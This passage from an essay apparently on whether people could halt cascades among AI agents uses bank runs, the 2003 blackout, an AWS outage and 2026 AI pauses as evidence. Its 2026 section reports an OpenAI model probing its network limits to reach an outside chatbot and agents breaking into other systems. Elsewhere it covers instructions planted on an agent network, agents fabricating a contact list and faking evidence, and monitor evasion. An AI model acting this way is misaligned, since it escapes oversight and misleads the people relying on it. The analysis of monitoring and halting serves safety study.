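A bank run is a cascade even when every depositor is a person, because each withdrawal gives other depositors more reason to withdraw. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Over 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. Supervisors had identified several weaknesses but did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

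On Wednesday 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion of new capital. On Thursday customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. On Friday they asked for another $100 billion, which the bank could not pay, and the state regulator closed it that day. Requests had more than doubled overnight, but they could not have doubled again, because the two days' requests already came to about 86 per cent of all deposits.

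The closure stopped withdrawals at one bank but did not reassure customers of other banks, who could now see what might happen to uninsured money. On Sunday the US Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that all Silicon Valley Bank depositors would have access to all their money from Monday morning, and they made a similar exception for Signature Bank. The Treasury secretary approved this after consulting the President and receiving recommendations from the boards of the Fed and the FDIC, which insures deposits.

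The guarantee came four days after the parent company's announcement. This is one of the better cases for the sceptic, because institutions noticed a run, understood what was driving it and removed the main reason for it. That did not end the trouble immediately. Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) describes the run as the start of a string of bank rescues. The authorities were also lucky that the bank failed on a Friday, which gave them two days with branches closed to agree on a plan.

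### If agents moved the deposits

A bank run carried out by AI agents might not leave banks and regulators a weekend to respond. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this possibility in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. TNOnline's *Fed* (2026) reported that an agent could instantly spot a better interest rate or a sign of a bank's stability and move its owner's money by itself. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reported Barr as saying that if many customers used similar agents, runs could unfold within minutes, before banks could manage their cash or regulators could step in.

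This scenario is hypothetical, and Barr was giving personal views. Large banks have reported a lesser problem, in which agents tried to act in customers' accounts when the banks could not confirm that the customer had agreed. Barr named no banks and gave no count of incidents. CNA reported that the warning about runs also covers legitimate agents that have their owners' permission, so checking identities would not remove the danger.

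Agents could also drain a bank without any panic. In September 2026 Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents such as Meta's Muse might soon move money from accounts paying 0.1 per cent to accounts paying up to 5 per cent. On $10,000, that would raise the yearly interest from $10 to as much as $500. The company that connects Muse to banks has announced that users can view their balances through it, but World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了* points out that the announcement does not mention moving money. Guaranteeing deposits, the remedy used in 2023, would not work well against such a drain, because the agents would be moving money to earn more interest rather than out of fear of losing it.

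Whether AI agents would all join a run on a bank or fund may depend on how they work. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Investors controlled by Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error, all withdrew even when the fund's investments were sound. Investors controlled by large language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but they were hard to predict when its condition was middling. This is mildly reassuring about assistants built on language models when a bank is healthy, but Silicon Valley Bank was not. The experiment also did not measure how quickly investors would withdraw.

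The danger Barr describes depends as much on how fast banks pay as on how fast agents request withdrawals. Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked for $100 billion on the Friday and did not get it. If agents sent the same requests in ten minutes, a bank that took a day to pay large sums would still have most of that day to respond, while one that paid instantly would have ten minutes.

### What people can undo later

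The cancelled trades of 2010 and the deposit guarantee of 2023 both undid harm after it had happened, so people had more time to act than the speed of events suggested. Undoing harm usually means moving the loss to someone better able to bear it. For example, the FDIC estimated in May 2023 that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost its insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

Deaths are different because they cannot be undone. Leaks of secrets are nearly as irreversible. If an agent posts a company's passwords online, the company can change them, but if it posts a patient's medical history, no one can recall every copy. Lost money is sometimes recoverable. A bank may be able to recover a mistaken transfer while the money is still in the recipient's account, but a cryptocurrency payment usually has no central operator who can reverse it.

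The point of no return may come long after the agents have finished or almost as soon as they start, depending on whether their actions can be reversed. When an agent leaks files or sends irrevocable payments, each action is final, and only a halt can limit the total harm. When the actions are reversible, people can be slower than the agents and still be in time. A delay can make an otherwise final action reversible for a while. If a bank holds every unusually large transfer for an hour, its staff have an hour to cancel it, however fast the agents are.

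In the medicines example, the agents did nearly all their work in one day, but most of it was still reversible that evening. The hospital groups could cancel orders or share out what had already arrived, and the bank could release the frozen accounts. The irreversible harm would come when a patient went without a drug for too long, which might take weeks for some patients and only a day for others.

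## Whether anyone would see and understand the cascade

The halting time starts before anyone knows there is a cascade to halt, and opacity can lengthen it in several ways. There may be no alarm, so nobody knows anything is wrong. Several organisations may each see part of the trouble while nobody sees all of it. Or everyone may know that something is badly wrong but not why. The remedies differ, since a better alarm doesn't help engineers who already know their system is down.

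### No alarm: Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the interim report *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The official final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs what the operators in FirstEnergy's control room knew and when.

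The operators relied on software that alerted them whenever an important piece of equipment changed state. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the software stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had no alarm to signal that this software had stopped working. At 2:41 the computer running the software failed. A backup computer took over the software in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Each computer's failure automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the first computer at 3:08, saw that its programs were running and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the operators, who were still receiving no alarms.

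Three high-voltage lines then failed, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41, because each touched a tree that had grown too tall. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. People elsewhere could see parts of this. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called at 2:32 and again at 3:19 about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. A nuclear plant reported voltage spikes. FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect trouble, but on somebody else's system. At 3:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, one of them finally told the IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers".

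Most of the monitoring system kept working and collecting accurate measurements, which the operators could have read screen by screen if they had known they needed to. They may have been worse off than with no alarm system, because they trusted the alarms and took their silence as a reason to disbelieve the callers.

The last chance to stop the cascade passed at 4:05:57, when a fourth major line disconnected, 60 minutes after the first line failed. For the first 36 of those minutes, the control room did not realise that its computers were not working properly. The remaining 24 minutes might have been enough to stop the cascade. The investigators concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2 per cent of the 61,800 MW in the area eventually affected, could have averted the blackout if done in time. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting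 off this demand and did not try to do it by hand.

The blackout then spread across much of the north-east within seven minutes, and most of the lines and power stations failed in the last three. More than 508 generating units shut down. As on the Iberian grid, nobody could have stopped this phase by hand, so preventing it depended on someone noticing the problem during the slow hour before it.

### No one with the whole picture

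Other control rooms had the information that FirstEnergy lacked. FirstEnergy's regional coordinator, MISO, received data about the first line failure, but its screens listed the switches that had opened rather than the line that had failed, and its staff worked out what had happened only that evening. These organisations at least had each other's telephone numbers and knew what a power line was supposed to do, while companies whose AI agents interact in a market may have neither advantage.

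*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, explains why it would be hard to see the whole cascade. Each company logs what its own agents do, and nobody can connect these logs unless the companies have agreed on a way to identify agents and share records. In the medicines example, a pharmacy chain's log would show a notice of delay followed by a large order, and a wholesaler's log would show a large order followed by a price rise. Someone would need both logs to see that the notice had led to the price rise, and neither firm has much reason to show its orders to the other.

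People may not be able to understand a cascade from the agents' messages either. Language models mostly write in ordinary language, so people can read the messages today, but two firms' agents can use a word such as "deadline" or "authorised" in different senses, and each log then looks correct on its own. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from the strategy it acts on. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could drift towards compressed formats that people cannot follow, because developers train them for performance rather than readability, though this is still mostly a forecast.

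A harder problem is that every action may look normal or nearly normal. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Riegler and Gautam found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to obey. A company whose agent obeyed one might notice only a single odd request to an outside service. In the medicines example, no request would look odd, but joining all the logs would still reveal the loop.

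Finally, agents at different firms can make the same mistake, and to each firm the agreement looks like confirmation that its own agent is right. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, evaluated more than 350 language models. When two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

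Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, one of the agents, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The people could tell because they could read the entire chat and every file, which nobody could do in a cascade among separate firms.

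Much of this evidence comes from experiments and small incidents. As of mid-2026, the organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. The point about separate logs is the least speculative, because it already applies to ordinary software that crosses company boundaries.

Regulators could collect some of the missing information themselves. Bill Foster, the senior Democrat on the US House subcommittee for financial institutions, warned regulators in June 2026 that they were not prepared for a bank run by AI agents. He told Banking Dive that only the Federal Reserve can stop a run on a medium-sized bank, by lending to it, and that it cannot do so with a three-month-old financial report. Foster wants regulators to have live dashboards that show which assets each bank could pledge for an emergency loan, even at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

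Large banks have such software internally, but small ones do not, so Foster proposes a free, open-source version. Banks would also have to agree on definitions, because two banks can now use the same reporting format but define a troubled mortgage differently. The dashboards could save the Federal Reserve time in a run, and the Fed could lend without knowing why the agents were withdrawing money. But the dashboards would cover only the firms that report to them. In the medicines example, a banking regulator might see the effects of the frozen accounts but would see none of the drug orders.

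### No explanation: Amazon's cloud, October 2025

Engineers can struggle to explain a failure even when one company owns every part. On the night of 19 October 2025, programs in Northern Virginia lost contact with DynamoDB, a database run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other firms. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and AWS engineers began investigating immediately. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to unlucky timing between automated components.

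Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its addresses in a directory. One component writes plans for what the directory should list, and three copies of another component, the Enactor, carry them out. AWS runs three independent copies for resilience. Each checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. That night the copies interfered with one another:

1. One Enactor met unusual delays and was still working through an old plan.
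2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and then started a clean-up process that deletes old ones.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was by now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every address for the database.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct it by hand. They took 50 minutes, from 11:48 p.m. to 12:38 a.m., to identify the directory as the source of the problem, and restored it by 2:25 a.m. The disruption continued for almost 12 hours after that first repair, until 2:20 p.m.

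Part of the reason is that the repair exposed a second failure. The system that starts new virtual servers must keep renewing a lease on each physical machine. It could not do this without DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out before they could finish, then rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines. The leases were back by 5:28, but a backlog of network settings then delayed new servers until 10:36.

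Engineers who fully understood why the directory was empty would still not have known how to clear the queue of leases. In a long cascade, people may have to work out what is happening several times, because the system has changed since it first failed. AWS's engineers could at least inspect the whole system. If the Enactors had belonged to three companies, each company's log would have shown only its own component following its rules.

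### Whether a halt needs an explanation

The best reply to these worries is that people can stop a cascade without understanding it, as long as they can see a symptom. The pause in E-mini trading came months before regulators could explain the 2010 crash. Knight's staff could have disconnected the order router without knowing which server was at fault. In Ohio, operators who saw low voltages and overloaded lines could have cut demand without knowing about the trees or the stalled software.

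The reply works well when a single measured quantity shows the harm and it is safe to stop everything. The E-mini market met both conditions, since everyone could see the price and a five-second pause did little harm, but many systems do not.

In Ohio some of the obvious symptoms came late. The three lines that touched trees were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency limits when they failed, so an alarm set at those limits would not have sounded for any of them. The third line ran about 20 per cent above its normal limit for about ten minutes. American Electric Power noticed, but the line failed while the utility was still discussing a remedy with its regional coordinator. The grid's frequency gave even less warning. When the fourth line disconnected and the last chance to stop the cascade passed, the frequency across the eastern grid rose by only 0.02 hertz, against a normal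 value of 60. Voltage around Cleveland did fall well below the safe level, and a rule that cut demand at low voltage might have worked, but FirstEnergy had no adequate rule of that kind in the area. Choosing voltage rather than frequency as the trigger requires understanding how the grid fails, so a halt that doesn't require anyone to explain the cascade as it happens may still depend on an explanation worked out years earlier.

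The medicines example has the same problem. The most obvious sign of a shortage is a patient leaving a pharmacy without their medicine, and by then switching off the purchasing agents would not help much.

People and machines can also respond to a real symptom by stopping the wrong thing. Protective relays on power lines disconnect a line when high current and low voltage indicate a short circuit. In 2003 overloaded lines gave the same readings without any short circuit. The relays disconnected them, which made the blackout spread faster and further, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Similarly, during the AWS recovery, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, marked some healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. and ended it at 9:36 by switching off the automatic removal,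 which was itself a safety mechanism.

To stop a cascade, people need to know which parts are feeding it and which are holding it back. That is more than a symptom can show them, but much less than a full explanation. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) proposes mapping the dependencies in an AI system in advance, from its hardware up to its agents, so that people can find weak points early and intervene in the right place. The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements. A map of the dependencies between firms would be at least as useful, but people would have to update it often if agents could choose new suppliers themselves.

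### AI systems as monitors

People cannot read millions of messages between agents as they are sent, but another AI system might be able to. It could search the logs, group similar events and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Reid and colleagues recommend tools of this kind, but warn that a monitor built on a language model can miss the same things the agents it watches miss.

The 60 per cent figure allows a rough estimate of how many errors a monitor might miss. Suppose a monitor answers each question itself and raises an alarm when the agent's answer differs. If it also gets half of the agent's failed questions wrong, and 60 per cent of those shared failures produce the same wrong answer, it misses 30 per cent of the agent's errors. If instead it erred on one question in ten, independently of the agent, and matched the agent's wrong answer in a third of their shared failures, it would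 miss only about 3 per cent. The one-half figure is only illustrative, but the example shows why a monitor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many errors it will catch.

In experiments, groups of models also often fail to catch errors and deception. Barrak studied a team in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the work. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, players have to identify a hidden adversary. Agents in the deceiving role won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In debates among several models, adding one persuasive adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

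These results may be too pessimistic about dedicated monitors. The models took part in the conversation, where others could mislead or persuade them, while a monitor can watch without replying and check claims against logs. Developers could lose that advantage if they reward agents in training for good scores from the monitor, since the agents might then learn to satisfy the monitor rather than behave well.

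Even an accurate monitor can produce more warnings than people can handle. Suppose agents take a million actions in a day, of which 100 belong to a dangerous cascade. A monitor that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless actions will produce about 1,090 warnings, of which only 8 per cent are real. At five minutes each, checking them would take 11 people a full working day. Something similar happened in Ohio in 2003, when MISO's analysis software listed several hundred potential violations at about 3 p.m., and there is no sign that its staff acted on the ones that mattered most. Grouping related warnings would greatly reduce the work, and language models may be good at that, but someone would still have to decide which group to look at first.

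For a cascade among firms, access to data may matter more than the monitor's intelligence. In the medicines example, anyone with access to all the orders could add them up in a spreadsheet and find that hospitals and pharmacies were buying several times their usual amount for the same number of patients. Even the most capable AI monitor inside a single hospital group would miss this, because it would see only one large order and a sensible reason for placing it.

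## Whether those in charge would accept the cost of stopping

Suppose an alarm has sounded, and the people on duty believe it and have a working switch. They may still leave the systems running, because a halt costs money at once and the disaster might never come. Economic dependence on the systems raises the cost of a halt, which makes the choice harder.

### When a halt is worth its price

For an operator in a sudden cascade, stopping is worthwhile when

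*probability of disaster × loss from the disaster > cost of stopping*

In an invented example, a halt costs $1 billion and the disaster would cost society $50 billion. A halt is then worth its cost if the chance of disaster with the systems still running is above 2 per cent (1 ÷ 50).

Suppose that a single firm decides. It bears the whole cost of the halt but only 5 per cent of the disaster, or $2.5 billion, and others bear the rest. The firm does best to keep running until the chance of disaster exceeds 40 per cent (1 ÷ 2.5). At a chance of 20 per cent, the halt would spare society an expected loss of $10 billion but spare the firm only $500 million, half the cost of the halt. The firm's managers could therefore refuse to stop even if they agreed with everyone else about the odds.

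Changing one assumption at a time moves the two thresholds by different amounts:

| Assumption | Halt pays for society above | Halt pays for the firm above |
|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 2% | 40% |
| The halt has only a 50% chance of preventing the disaster | 4% | 80% |
| The firm also loses $1 billion of business to rivals that keep running | 2% | 80% |
| The government refunds half the firm's cost | 2% | 20% |
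| A smaller halt costs $100 million and has a 50% chance of working | 0.4% | 8% |

Lost business barely changes society's threshold because rivals gain most of what the firm loses. Both the second and third rows of the table would apply to a hospital group in the medicines example, because it would lose supplies if it stopped its own purchasing agent, and stopping it probably wouldn't end the cascade.

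False alarms make stopping harder to defend. An alarm that is right one time in twenty signals a 5 per cent chance of disaster, well above society's 2 per cent threshold for stopping. Obeying it every time would mean twenty halts, costing $20 billion in total, for each $50 billion disaster prevented. Society would come out ahead, but nineteen of the halts would look like expensive mistakes, and a manager who kept ordering them might be fired before preventing a disaster. Fear of blame can also encourage stopping, since a manager who ignored a correct alarm could be held responsible for the damage.

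Waiting for better evidence is sometimes right. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a cascade is heading for disaster, and ten more minutes would show whether it is. Halting now would certainly cost $1 billion, while waiting saves that money nine times out of ten. On these figures, society should wait only if a cascade that is heading for disaster has less than about an 18 per cent chance of passing the point of no return during those ten minutes. That is probably true of a cascade that doubles every day, but probably not of one that doubles every minute.

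Rules meant to keep services running can discourage a halt. British regulators require financial firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, the most disruption they can accept. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), warns that taking systems offline to contain an AI-driven cyberattack may push a service beyond that tolerance, "with regulatory consequences". A bank's managers might therefore hesitate to order a halt even when regulators would want one.

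### Costly halts that people did order

On 11 September 2001 US air traffic managers closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first attack. According to the 9/11 Commission's final report (2004), the first hijacked airliner struck the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. At 9:42 the Federal Aviation Administration's command centre learned that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon, and its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, and the government began to reopen the airspace on 13 September.

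Congress soon gave the airlines $5 billion in compensation and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The $5 billion overstates the cost of the halt because it also covered losses from the attacks during the rest of the year. Sliney's agency did not have to weigh that cost against its own profits, and it had authority over every airline, so no carrier could gain by staying in the air. These conditions were much better for a halt than most firms would face, but the order to land still came after three airliners had hit buildings.

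Colonial Pipeline's shutdown in 2021 is better evidence about private firms. The company carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that an employee found a ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May. A supervisor ordered a shutdown to keep the malware from spreading to the pipeline's controls. Staff began the shutdown at 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10.

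Colonial did not resume pumping until 12 May. Filling stations ran dry, and the average US petrol price rose above $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014, according to the Energy Information Administration. Colonial also paid the attackers about $4.4 million, of which the Justice Department later recovered about $2.3 million. Drivers and fuel sellers, rather than Colonial, bore much of the wider cost. But Colonial owned the pipeline that the attackers might have damaged, so it would have borne far more than 5 per cent of the loss from any damage. By the calculation above, a firm in that position should stop early, as Colonial did.

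### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how long it can take to ground an aircraft in daily use when the danger is uncertain. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Faulty sensor data had caused the software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

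Within weeks of the crash, the FAA estimated in a risk assessment that, without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The US House transportation committee described the assessment in its final report on the aircraft (2020). The FAA in effect bet that the new software would arrive before the next crash. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

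China grounded the aircraft the next day. On 12 March the FAA said its review had found no basis for doing the same, but on 13 March it grounded the aircraft, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. The FAA lifted its order 20 months later, on 18 November 2020, allowing the aircraft to return to service in the United States. By January 2020 Boeing had estimated its own costs at about $18.6 billion.

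The response to the first Boeing 737 MAX crash resembled a narrow halt. It changed what pilots did but kept the aircraft flying, which was much cheaper than grounding the fleet, and it did not prevent a second crash. Even then, the FAA seems to have wanted evidence of a common cause before it would ground the aircraft, a much stricter test than whether the probable loss exceeded the cost of grounding. Grounding the fleet in November 2018 would have been very expensive, and Boeing could have argued that better pilot training was enough. The people in charge would have at least as many reasons to wait during a cascade in which every AI agent behaves normally.

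Three well-known cases suggest that people accept very large losses when the threat is obvious and immediate, but wait for more evidence when the systems look normal most of the time. These cases cannot show how often people stop in time.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI companies have recently stopped some of their own work. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was looking for obscure information in an exercise that was supposed to be offline. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the model probed its network restrictions until it reached an outside chatbot. The model tried a simple question about France, then sent the chatbot 18 more requests for help with its task.

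OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about the run, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying this caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI had announced a rule for such doubts a month earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that staff must immediately pause the training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms, because staff no longer have to prove a danger before they stop, and nobody can fairly blame them for an unnecessary halt. In September the halt took five times the 30 minutes that the rule allowed for checking.

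According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It first stopped the affected run and later decided to pause the rest. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the wider decision hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September that OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites in other incidents. The wider decision came about five days after the model reached the chatbot.

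This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The first followed a July incident in which its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI said in August that a significant number of workloads remained paused until they met a new security standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had just argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI stopped some of its work while a rival kept going. This counts against the strongest claims that competition rules out a halt. But the pauses were short, and a longer one would have given rivals more of an advantage. Governments can reason the same way. Condon quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it wanted to keep its lead over China.

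In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a kill switch for its research. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue before producing output. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the software refuses further requests. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum of 35 seconds between the decision and the end of the model's output. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the models also stop.

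The September run continued for roughly 250 times as long as those 35 seconds. Most of the delay came before anyone gave an effective order to stop, so a faster switch alone would have saved little time. Letting the monitor trigger the stop could save far more, but would also cause some unnecessary halts. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a halt.

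OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company will give up some research time for safety, but they are weak evidence about whether companies would stop systems that customers rely on. A laboratory pause mostly leaves computers idle and delays research. Stopping a live service would also disrupt customers, such as pharmacies filling prescriptions, who might sue or leave. Raj reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that OpenAI has separate means of taking down the models it serves to customers, but the September pause did not test whether the company would accept the consequences of using them.

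### How much depends on AI today

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority's fourth survey of AI in British finance, published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 per cent used AI, up from 75 per cent in 2024, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the range of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. Most of the detailed findings describe only the 105 firms that completed the full survey, not the whole industry.

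Among the 105, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the shares with more independent agents:

| Agents in use | Share of firms | Approximate number out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Can take actions within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Have conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
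| Have broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

Fewer than 10 per cent of firms expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If these answers are typical, most firms could switch off their agents now and still make payments, though less efficiently.

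The survey counts each firm equally, though, and one large bank may matter more than fifty small ones. Lewis Silkin reports that the ten respondents with the most AI systems had 62 per cent of the systems that firms rated as highly material. Firms also already depend more on suppliers than on agents. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 per cent of reported provider relationships. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

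The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, published its own assessment on 26 November in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026). According to Business Quarter, the committee considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still limited. HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*, a German summary of press coverage, reports that firms do not yet regard AI as critical to their business. That fits the survey's figures on autonomy, although some firms evidently consider individual systems highly material. The *Financial Stability Report* also warns that common technologies and providers are making firms more interconnected.

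So it matters who orders the halt. A bank that switches off its own agent mainly inconveniences itself. The trade body UK Finance points out that a supplier that stops a shared service as a precaution could disrupt many firms at once.

One example from American health care involves ordinary software rather than AI. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, processed about 15 billion transactions a year, including insurance claims and prescriptions. On 21 February 2024, criminals encrypted its systems. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the company immediately cut the connections to Change's data centres, before it knew how the attackers had got in.

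The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March. It found that 94 per cent had suffered financially and 74 per cent reported effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. The association was lobbying for financial help at the time, so its figures should be treated with some caution. UnitedHealth put its own cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion. The attack caused much of this harm directly, so these figures do not measure the harm done by the disconnection. But the company did cut off a service on which a large part of the country's hospitals depended.

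### Later and narrower, but rarely impossible

Dependence raises the cost of stopping, but it often raises the loss from a disaster as well, because a halt and a disaster would hurt the same hospitals and banks. The threshold for stopping depends on the ratio of the two. If a full halt in the invented example cost $25 billion instead of $1 billion, society should wait until the chance of disaster reached 50 per cent. If it cost more than $50 billion, a full halt would never be worthwhile, even if disaster were certain. An operator who cut power to a whole country to prevent a blackout would be in roughly that position.

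Operators can often stop part of a system instead of all of it. In Ohio in 2003, cutting about 2 per cent of the affected area's electricity demand could have kept the power on for the rest. A halt that causes little disruption can be worth ordering much earlier than a full one, even if it works only half the time. In the medicines example, a cap on order sizes would be much easier to accept than switching off every purchasing agent, since routine orders would still go through.

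A narrow halt may fail and use up the time needed for a broader one. The FAA's instructions to pilots did not prevent the second crash, and Knight Capital's attempted repair spread the fault to more servers. A narrow halt is therefore a good first step if the cascade is slow, but it is risky in a fast one unless operators decide beforehand how long they will give it before they stop everything.

Governments can also make a firm more willing to stop by promising to share the cost, as Congress did for the airlines after the event. A promise made in advance would speed up a halt more, but firms that expect compensation may take less care to prevent cascades.

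On present evidence, dependence on AI agents would seldom make a halt impossible, at least in British finance, where few firms give agents much freedom. It is more likely to make firms stop late and stop too little, especially when the danger is unclear and most of the loss would fall on others. That could change quickly. In April 2026 the Bank of England wrote that the risks from advanced AI in finance were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". In December an expert group convened by the Bank warned that firms' ability to replace their AI suppliers would probably grow more slowly than their use of AI, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England*. If so, a full halt will become more costly, and firms that have not arranged a cheaper partial one will have more reason to keep their agents running.

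## Who can stop the agents of many firms at once

A firm that accepts the cost of a halt can still switch off only its own agents, and the other firms' agents may keep the cascade going. Suppose three pharmacy chains of equal size are driving a rush for medicines, and each round of orders leads to another round twice as large. If one chain stops, orders still grow by a third each round. If two stop, each round is a third smaller than the last and the rush dies out. More generally, if each round is R times as large as the one before, a halt has to cover a share of the agents, measured by the size of their orders, greater than

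*1 − 1/R*

This share is 17 per cent when R is 1.2, half when R is 2 and 75 per cent when R is 4. The formula assumes that the agents all react about equally strongly and that nobody takes over the stopped firms' business. If the customers of a closed pharmacy chain go to its rivals, the rivals will order more and the halt will achieve less. But if every reaction passes through one bank, stopping that bank's agent is enough.

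### One owner, shared rules or neither

Who can order a wider halt depends on what rules the agents have in common. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation runs every agent and can stop them all. Knight Capital was in this position with its order router.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or which an intermediary sets. Each can stop only its own agents, but the rules can give the operator of a shared platform power over everything that passes through it. The CME had this power over the E-mini in 2010.
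- **Open environments:** agents deal with strangers over public infrastructure, and no central authority exists. A firm can refuse to deal with an agent it cannot identify, and firms can adopt common standards voluntarily, but nobody can order a general halt.

The sterling market of 2016 and the medicines example fall between federated governance and an open environment. A pharmacy chain has a contract with its wholesaler, but no contract gives anyone power over the chain, the hospitals and the bank together.

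Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation enters a tier by deciding where to deploy its agents. Pharmacies and hospitals could therefore agree to let their agents buy only through one marketplace, whose operator could cap everyone's orders at once. But if that marketplace failed, none of them could buy.

Consumers' agents are harder to bring under shared rules. Reid and colleagues give OpenClaw and Hermes as examples of agents that pursue open-ended requests for their users. A company's staff usually need approval from risk and compliance departments before deploying such an agent, while a consumer can simply start using one. In the bank run that Michael Barr described, many of the agents would belong to depositors, so the bank could delay payments but could not switch those agents off.

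### Stops that the law requires

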